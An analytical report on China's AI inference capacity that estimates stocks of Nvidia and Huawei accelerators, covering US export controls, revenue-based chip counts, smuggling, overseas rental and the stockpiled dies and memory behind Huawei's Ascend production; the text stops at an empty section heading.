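# Older AI Chips, Pre-Restriction Stockpiles and a Country's Inference Capacity

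## What inference capacity is, and why older chips count towards it

A country's inference capacity is the rate at which its AI chips can run already-trained models. Since October 2022, the United States has barred the sale of one kind of AI chip after another to China. Each ban stopped new deliveries but did not remove the chips already delivered, and Chinese companies, above all Huawei, have kept adding chips of their own. This raises the question of how much AI a country can run on the chips it already has. Most of the evidence comes from China because it has the largest restricted stock and the best data.

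Inference capacity depends on the speed of the chips as well as their number. Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in 2025, does 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as the company's 2020 A100, but it reads its memory only about four times as fast. Whether an A100 counts as a seventh or a quarter of a B300 depends on the task, and for much of the work of running a model, a quarter is the closer estimate.

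Inference capacity is usually measured in tokens per second. A token is the piece of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes in one step. A figure in tokens per second is hard to interpret without knowing which model is running and how fast each user receives text. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on Huawei chips. Cutting the permitted wait between tokens from 50 milliseconds to 15 reduced each chip's output by more than two-thirds, even though the model and hardware stayed the same.

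### Inside an accelerator

An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Its two main components, according to the research group Epoch AI, are logic and memory. The logic die, a piece of silicon, does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and consists of vertically stacked memory dies, connected to the logic by thousands of very short wires. This memory holds the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while the model runs.

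Four chip specifications matter in this report. The arithmetic rate is the number of calculations per second, in trillions (TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part, TOPS for whole numbers). It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 and INT8 use eight, and FP4 uses four. Halving the bits usually doubles the rate but loses some accuracy. One version of Huawei's Ascend 910B has a theoretical peak of 295 TFLOPS in FP16 and 590 TOPS in INT8, according to *AscendFHE* (2026). Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much of a model fits on one chip. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is how fast data moves between the memory and the logic. Chip-to-chip link speed is how fast one accelerator can pass data to its neighbours.

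The link between chips matters because large models do not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has, and users' text needs additional memory.

### Training, prefill and decode

In training, developers set a model's parameters by passing large amounts of text through it in batches and adjusting the parameters after each one. Thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks and exchange results throughout, so a slow link leaves them idle, as Epoch AI notes in a study of Chinese computing hardware. Inference uses the trained model without changing its parameters. Requests from different users are largely independent, so an operator can serve them from separate groups of chips of different ages and in different buildings. Having a scattered and mixed stock of chips therefore reduces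 a country's inference capacity much less than its training capacity.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the user's entire input at once. The chip fetches each parameter from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next, so the chip's arithmetic rate limits the speed of this stage. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before it.

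During both stages the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far, so that it does not have to compute them again. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds, which are two sets of numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the cache's size as about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 7 gigabytes on DeepSeek's model and 52 on Meta's.

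Decode depends on memory bandwidth because the chip must reread the parameters in use and the KV cache at every step, and does very little computation with each number. According to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, can perform about 295 FP16 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and an A100 can perform about 153. Generating text for a single user takes roughly one operation per byte, so the logic is idle nearly all the time, and a faster logic die would only be idle for longer. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users in the same step, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. It must still read each user's KV cache separately, and each user waits longer as the group grows.

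Huawei makes separate chips for prefill and decode. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's Eric Xu announced two chips with the same logic die but different memory. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has cheaper memory, while the Ascend 950DT, for decode and training, has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI interprets the split as a response to scarcity, with Huawei saving its limited HBM for the work that needs it most.

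As a fair first approximation, inference depends on memory bandwidth while training depends on arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank paper from the Institute for Progress, draws roughly this distinction. But training needs bandwidth too, and Xu pointed out that AI agents, which work through long documents and long histories of their own actions, are increasing the amount of computation needed before the first token appears. A chip with good memory and weak logic will perform poorly on that kind of work.

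### How a chip falls behind

A trailing-edge accelerator is one or more generations behind the best on sale, usually because it is old, like the A100. Others, such as Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20, are behind from the day they ship because the maker weakened them to comply with export rules. Huawei's Ascends trail because Chinese factories cannot make transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips. Xu said in his speech that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

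The table compares the main chips in China's stock with the H100 and B300. Arithmetic rates are theoretical peaks in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | First shipped | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Link (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | none | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | none | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
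| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 (FP8) | none | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 295–400 | 590 or more (INT8) | none | 64 | 1.6–1.8 | 392 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 755 | about 1,500 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| *Nvidia H100* | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | none | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| *Nvidia B300* | 2025 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 (FP8) | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

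Several of these entries are less certain than they look. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes, and the link speed in the table is a third-party estimate. The name also covers several grades of chip. *MindVL* (2025) lists 400 TFLOPS for the 910B1 and 376 for the 910B2, while *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 295 for a "910B" with no grade given, the same as the *AscendFHE* figure for the 910B3. Multiplying a count of 910Bs by 400 TFLOPS may therefore overstate the total by a third.

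The 910C's specifications are easy to understate, because the chip consists of two dies in one package and Xue and colleagues report figures for each die: 379 TFLOPS, 64 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes per second. The whole chip has twice these figures. Its 758 TFLOPS is close to the 752 that follows from the official-style rating in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Descriptions from engineers who run the chip do not support the earlier conclusion by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that Huawei cut the 910C's specifications back to the level of the 910B.

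The H100's link runs at 900 gigabytes per second. For the H800, *MindVL* lists 600 and Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give 400. The lower figure is better supported, because DeepSeek trained a model on 2,048 H800s and *SMC-AI* (2026), whose experiments also used H800s, gives 400 too. Some data sheets print arithmetic rates that assume half the numbers are zero ("sparsity"), which doubles the figure. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) marks these rates with an asterisk, but press reports often don't mark them.

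Trailing-edge chips count for more in inference than their arithmetic rates suggest because, as the table shows, most compare better with the H100 on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The A100 has 32% of the H100's FP16 rate and 61% of its bandwidth. The 910C has about 76% and 96%, and the H20 has 15% and 119%. The new 950DT has about half the H100's FP8 rate and somewhat more bandwidth. The H800 is the exception, since Nvidia cut only the chip-to-chip link and left the logic and memory unchanged.

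The newest hardware also has a smaller lead in bandwidth than in arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the B300's FP4 arithmetic speed at 6.75 times the 950DT's, while its bandwidth is only twice as high. Chips without FP4 circuits can still get much of the benefit of four-bit storage. The Institute for Progress explains that an H100 can store a model's parameters in four bits and convert them to eight for the calculation. This halves the data the chip moves for those parameters, which is most of what decode needs, but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

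The 950DT is the only chip in the table that was barely available by late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, in September Huawei reported good test results and expected Chinese developers to start training on the chip in 2027, but admitted that it could not make enough chips for its home market.

### What each restriction closed off

Four US rules, each with its own date, determine which foreign chips and parts China could stockpile.

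The October 2022 export rule ended legal additions to China's stock of A100s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, summarises the rule as covering chips at or above the A100's level. The ban applied to chips with both a high arithmetic rate and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower links. The A800, an A100 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, shipped in October, and the H800 followed before the end of the year.

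In October 2023 the US government closed that route, so no more A800s and H800s could legally be added to the stock. The new rule replaced the link test with limits on total processing performance, which is the arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits in the format, and on performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the die. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits, and its score of 2,368 is just under a threshold of 2,400. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described it at the time as "perfectly straddling the line". Neither limit covered memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, even though the H20 has only a seventh of the H100's arithmetic rate.

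The December 2024 restriction set a limit on HBM's bandwidth relative to the area of the memory package. It covered memory sold on its own, but not memory already inside a permitted accelerator. Huawei had been buying HBM from South Korea for its Ascend chips, and it kept making chips from its stockpile long after the restriction stopped these sales.

In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or the two combined. Memory bandwidth, the specification that matters most for decode, had become a test for whole accelerators two and a half years after the first rule. In KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, an executive said that every major Chinese technology company had stockpiled H20s in advance. Another source put the rush orders at more than $12 billion,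 of which several billion dollars' worth arrived in time.

Free sale ended on these dates, but smuggling continued, and in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow exports of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the subject of a further US rule in November 2026, were never part of the domestic stock.

### Chips in storage and chips in servers

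Inventory is the chips a company has bought but not yet used. The installed base is the chips in working servers. Confusing the two produces large errors, and a 2025 press story shows how easily this happens.

That year the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were testing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. TweakTown's *China prepares for its AI future without NVIDIA* repeated the story under a headline about a stockpile that "runs dry in early 2026". Kaur's Reuters article, *Chinese tech companies prepare for AI future without Nvidia, FT reports*, described a "dwindling stockpile" and added that Reuters could not immediately confirm the account. A reader might conclude that China's Nvidia-based services would shut down within a year.

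Running a model does not use up a chip, however. Only the companies' unused inventory could run out, which would leave them unable to expand using Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls* reports more carefully that executives said they had enough chips for development to continue without disruption until early 2026. The chips already in servers kept working after that date. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also distinguished between training and inference in remarks quoted by TweakTown. He said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models and could potentially use other chips for its growing inference needs.

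An installed base of chips shrinks slowly. Epoch AI assumes, in the notes to its chip sales data, that a chip typically lasts three to six years. The earliest A100s, from mid-2020, reached six years in mid-2026, and no H20 will reach three years before February 2027. Chips in inventory produce no tokens until somebody installs and powers them. Moving a chip from a warehouse to a server increases capacity but not the total stock of chips, so an estimate that adds a reported "stockpile" to the sum of all past purchases counts the same chips twice.

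To estimate a country's inference capacity, an analyst counts the foreign and domestic chips it holds, by chip model, including those still to be made from stockpiled parts. The analyst calculates from the specifications how many tokens per second each chip model could serve, then corrects the figure using measurements from real services. The next step is to convert the different chips to a common unit, the best known being H100-equivalents, and allow for serving methods that raise output. The analyst then subtracts chips that are broken, unpowered or idle. The resulting estimate needs checking against independent evidence before anyone draws conclusions from it.

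## Counting the foreign chips a country holds or rents

Neither Nvidia nor the companies that buy its chips publish how many it has sold in China. The most detailed public count of China's foreign chips, by Epoch AI, therefore starts by dividing the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter by the price of its chips.

AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, is the easiest example. It disclosed that its 2025 sales to China included $390 million of the MI308X, a chip it had designed to meet the export rules. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners puts the price at about $12,000 each, which implies about 32,500 chips.

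### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's sales are harder to estimate because the company rarely discloses revenue for individual chip models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with Nvidia's Data Center division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips. Nvidia splits the division's revenue into networking, such as cables and switches, and compute, which has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue and treats 95–99% of it as hardware, since a little comes from software and cloud rental. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later.

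Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among the products. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, so Epoch AI bases the split mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for example, that by January 2023 the H100 was already bringing in much more revenue than the A100.

Epoch AI then works out China's share. It assumes that Chinese customers bought all the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. For chips sold worldwide, it has to estimate what fraction went to China.

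The last step is to divide by an average price, which Epoch AI takes from press reports and analysts. These often leave unclear whether the price is for the chip alone or for its share of a complete server, and the difference can be large. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server cost about 38% more than its eight chips. But other companies, such as Dell, assemble most of the servers, so the extra revenue that reaches Nvidia is much smaller. Epoch AI allows for it by using wide price ranges. The whole calculation is:

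chips in China = compute revenue × the product's share × China's share ÷ average price

The H20 is a convenient example because its sales period lines up with Nvidia's reporting periods. Nvidia began shipping it in February 2024, at the start of a fiscal year, and the licence requirement of April 2025 came at the end of a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the chip made up about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue and sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. The average prices below are the geometric means of those ranges.

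| Period | H20 revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | 13% of $102.3 billion = $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
| Feb – Apr 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
| Total | $17.9 billion | | 1.49 million |

The same revenue buys 1.24 million chips at the top of both price ranges and 1.79 million at the bottom.

The 13% is an uncertain guide to H20 sales because it is China's share of Nvidia's total revenue. OODA Loop's *Chinese tech giants scamper to order $16B Nvidia AI chips* puts that share at $17.11 billion out of $130.5 billion, and both totals include networking equipment and gaming cards. If Chinese customers had spent the entire $17.11 billion on H20s, they would have received 1.4 million in that fiscal year instead of 1.09 million, so the true figure should be below 1.4 million. Two pieces of evidence favour the lower count. Analysts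 quoted by Reuters in February 2025 estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024. In the quarter after that fiscal year, for which H20 revenue is available separately, the chip's share of compute revenue was again about 13%.

Outsiders have also had one chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of 8% and 15% are small for a calculation that relies on press reports for its prices. But Huang's figures left out China, so they can't be used to check Epoch AI's estimate of China's share.

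### What China bought before each ban

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists the legal purchases chip by chip using Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Legally on sale in China | Assumed price | Chips bought | How China's share was estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 – Oct 2022 | $10,000–15,000 | 198,000 | Guess at a share of world sales |
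| A800 | Oct 2022 – Oct 2023 | about $12,000 | 121,000 | China's share of data-centre revenue |
| H800 | late 2022 – Oct 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | 116,000 | China's share of data-centre revenue |
| H20 | Feb 2024 – Apr 2025 | $10,000–15,000 | 1,495,000 | Nearly all sales were to China |

Together these come to about 1.9 million chips, more than three-quarters of them H20s. ChinaTalk gives the counts down to the single chip, far more precision than the method can support. It adds about 3,000 MI250X chips, AMD's counterpart to the A100.

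The A100 count is the least certain. Nvidia sold the same A100 everywhere, so the count depends on a guess about what share went to China. Epoch AI thinks it was probably between 10% and 20%. If the count of 198,000 corresponds to a 15% share, that range implies about 132,000 to 264,000 chips.

The years covered by the A100 figure are also unclear. ChinaTalk describes it as purchases since the chip's release in 2020, but Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022. Nvidia's compute revenue for the fiscal year to January 2023 equals about 920,000 A100s at $12,200 each. A one-fifth Chinese share would be about 185,000, and the ban took effect months before that fiscal year ended. So the 198,000 figure must include some earlier deliveries or be based on a larger Chinese share or a lower price.

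The A100 count has little effect on the total. An error of 66,000 A100s equals the memory bandwidth of 33,000 H20s, about 2% of the H20 stock.

The A800 and H800 counts are better, though they depend on each other. Nvidia never disclosed its revenue from either chip. Epoch AI inferred their combined revenue from China's 19% share of data-centre sales at the time, then split it between the two. Since an H800 cost more than twice as much as an A800, the total number of chips depends on the split. Moving $300 million from the H800 to the A800 removes about 10,000 H800s and adds 25,000 A800s. The quarterly estimates also have wide ranges. For the second quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates 26,000 A800s, with a range of 20,000 to 34,000.

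The H20 count is the most reliable of the four, although a few of the chips went outside China. Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside the country in the last quarter of H20 sales, which is roughly 44,000 chips, or 3% of the total.

All four figures are for chips sold. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a data centre and start running. This delay no longer matters much for purchases that ended in April 2025, but it does for recent imports.

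### Orders placed ahead of a ban

Chinese companies have twice placed very large orders when they expected a ban. *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (Data Center Dynamics, 2023) reports that by August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of chips for delivery that year, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion for 2024. They feared that Washington was about to ban the A800 as well. The October 2023 rule banned it before any of the 2024 deliveries were due.

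Large advance orders do not always indicate stockpiling. Qian (2023) reported in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* that Nvidia told the news outlet Yicai that internet companies routinely order many months ahead. Still, the 100,000 A800s are a useful check on the revenue method, and they fit well with its estimate of 121,000 for all Chinese buyers over the full year of legal sales.

The second rush was for the H20. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a cut-off, then asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The licence requirement came before then, and Nvidia delivered fewer than they had requested. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

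At $11,400 each, the $16 billion of orders would buy 1.4 million H20s. Nvidia's H20 revenue from February to April was $4.6 billion, enough for about 400,000. An analyst who treated the orders as deliveries would count around a million chips that China never received. Adding the $12 billion of rush orders in KrASIA's report would inflate the count further, since the two figures include many of the same orders by the same companies.

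### Legal imports since the bans

China has also obtained foreign chips through channels unrelated to pre-restriction stock. Any count should list these chips separately, because they are mostly different models and the evidence for them is much poorer.

The H200 is the main chip that needs a US licence. After the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would allow sales to China, Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 from existing stock. Shipments had not begun by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI. By then the obstacle was Chinese officials' worry about depending on American technology.

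In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months, and small numbers had come in by indirect routes. This suggests there were a few tens of thousands of H200s on the mainland. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the chip to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

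Even the H200s that arrive may add little to inference capacity. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips first for inference. An estimate that counted all 600,000 H200s as part of China's inference capacity would be wrong about where the chips are and how they are used.

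ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US export rules permit. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price. They were still only orders as of November 2026, so the cards belong in the count only as they arrive.

The market research firm IDC reports a much larger number of recent deliveries, with 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier. IDC did not specify which products these were or whether they included smuggled chips. Few can have been H200s, because reported H200 arrivals are so small.

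IDC's category is probably wider than Epoch AI's. IDC's 44% fall to 678,000 units implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's method gives only about 400,000 H20s for February to April that year, and unrestricted H20 sales stopped in April. Weaker data-centre cards, which Epoch AI leaves out, could explain most of the gap. The 678,000 therefore can't simply be added to the 1.5 million H20s, and nobody can calculate how many tokens per second these units could serve without knowing which chips they are.

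### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are hard to count because everyone involved has a reason to hide them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, they would account for about 6% of the inference capacity China acquired that year.

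ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the highest median. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, from Epoch AI's comparison. Its last column uses H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak arithmetic rate as a multiple of an H100's.

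| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, total to end of 2025 | H100e, total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

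The medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model. The gap is wider when measured in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which can do roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

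The smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public add up to about 157,000 chips, though courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Estimates of the total depend on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that anywhere from 10% to 80% has been uncovered. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a US case against employees of the server maker Supermicro.

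Trade statistics offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI values the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case at $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of similar chips, it would represent about 100,000 of them. That is consistent with the estimates in the table, but it covers only one country, and mismatched trade records can have other causes.

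China has legally bought about four times as many Nvidia chips as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. But Epoch AI estimates that the legal chips have a lower total arithmetic rate, about 400,000 H100e compared with 660,000 for the smuggled ones, because most of the legal chips are H20s. The H100e figure greatly understates the H20s' capacity for decode, which depends on memory bandwidth.

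### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, chiefly in Southeast Asia. These are often the newest models, which they can't legally import. ChinaTalk estimates the rented capacity at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up the capacity of data centres known or believed to serve Chinese customers, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. It then scaled up the total to allow for unreported deals, and the size of that adjustment is largely guesswork.

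Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, told The Straits Times that, by her estimate, overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's medians imply a similar share, about 37%. The Institute for Progress also arrived at about a million H100e, but for the end of 2026, and projected 2.8 million a year later. It made that projection before the United States changed the rules.

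Until November 2026, US law did not clearly cover this kind of rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, had advised that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power.

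National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the metric used in the October 2023 rule. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the threshold, nor does splitting a contract between sites that share workloads.

The rule also covers chips already installed, so an overseas data centre needs authorisation if it starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Existing operations have 90 days to obtain it, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), which gives them until mid-February 2027. BIS will consider applications case by case. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. One exception, according to Buchanan Ingersoll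 & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), allows commercial recommender systems, which choose products and content for users, provided the use is reported to BIS.

The first effects have been on expansion. Within a week, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project that would have served ByteDance. Sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* said Tencent might move as much as half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers already can't meet demand.

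No one knows how much capacity Chinese firms have already lost, because the 90 days have not run out. A careful count would treat the million H100e as a pre-rule figure and exclude the expansion planned for 2027.

Some of this rented capacity was not serving users. The reaction to the rule suggests that Chinese companies could use it for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The developer Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. If developers now move their training back to China, it will compete with inference for the chips there, so the loss of rented chips could reduce domestic inference capacity even if the number of chips in the country stays the same.

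### Owner, location and double counting

Because chips can be rented, a count must separate who owns a chip from where it is and who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip as China's if it was sold to a company based there. By that definition, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's estimate is about an eighth. The two figures mostly measure different things, because ChinaTalk's includes smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch AI's leaves out, as well as chips from smaller Chinese makers.

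A country's companies may also own chips located abroad. Quartz (2026) reported on a dispute over whether Chinese companies had acquired restricted chips, including Blackwells, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The US government could not easily take back any chips held this way, but they would depend on foreign electricity and a foreign government's goodwill. A count of chips on Chinese soil should exclude them.

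The country where Nvidia books a sale is an even poorer guide to where the chips are. Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, including some of its revenue from Taiwan and China. Dividing that sum by the price of a chip would count many chips that were never in Singapore.

A smuggled chip can be counted twice because Nvidia records it as a sale to a customer outside China. The chip can then appear in the total for that customer's country and again in China's smuggled total. Evidence about smuggling can also lead to double counting, since one investigation may find chips leaving a supplier and another may find the same chips on sale in China. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate from each of these two kinds of evidence and averaged them instead of adding them.

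A rented chip in Malaysia can likewise appear under both its American owner and its Chinese user. Both entries are correct, but a world total should count the chip only once. Epoch AI made a related mistake when it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without subtracting them from the "Other" category, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about that much computing power abroad.

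## Counting domestic accelerators and the stockpiled parts inside them

Many of the chips that Chinese companies sell as their own contain foreign parts. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). In shipment statistics, a "domestic" chip is one that a Chinese company designed, so past shipments are a poor guide to how many chips China can make once the foreign parts run out.

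### Dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI values the dies at roughly $500 million and says Huawei bought them through another company, Sophgo.

Most of the memory arrived legally. The US government announced its restriction on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China about 7 million stacks in those four weeks. Samsung delivered 11.4 million stacks in all, and other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

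Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Even if a fifth of the assembled chips failed, that month's deliveries were enough for 700,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

### The scarcest part sets the limit

A finished accelerator needs working dies, HBM and a package that joins them, so a surplus of one part is no use without the others. The count is:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

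Epoch AI assumes that 80% of assembled chips work, a share known as the packaging yield. A 910C contains two dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, while the older 910B contains one die and four stacks.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. If Huawei had put all its foreign parts into 910Cs, the TSMC dies would have been enough for 1.16 million chips (0.8 × 2.9 million ÷ 2) and the memory for 1.04 million (0.8 × 10.4 million ÷ 8). Memory is the tighter limit even before counting any Chinese dies. Patel and colleagues say the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but that figure is 13 million divided by eight, without allowing for failed packages or other buyers.

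Chinese dies make the imbalance much larger. Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into dies.) They calculated that a single-digit percentage of this capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies. They estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

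If more memory became available, Huawei could use its spare dies to make more Ascends in much less time than it would take to start from new wafers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

### How much of the stockpile was left by 2026

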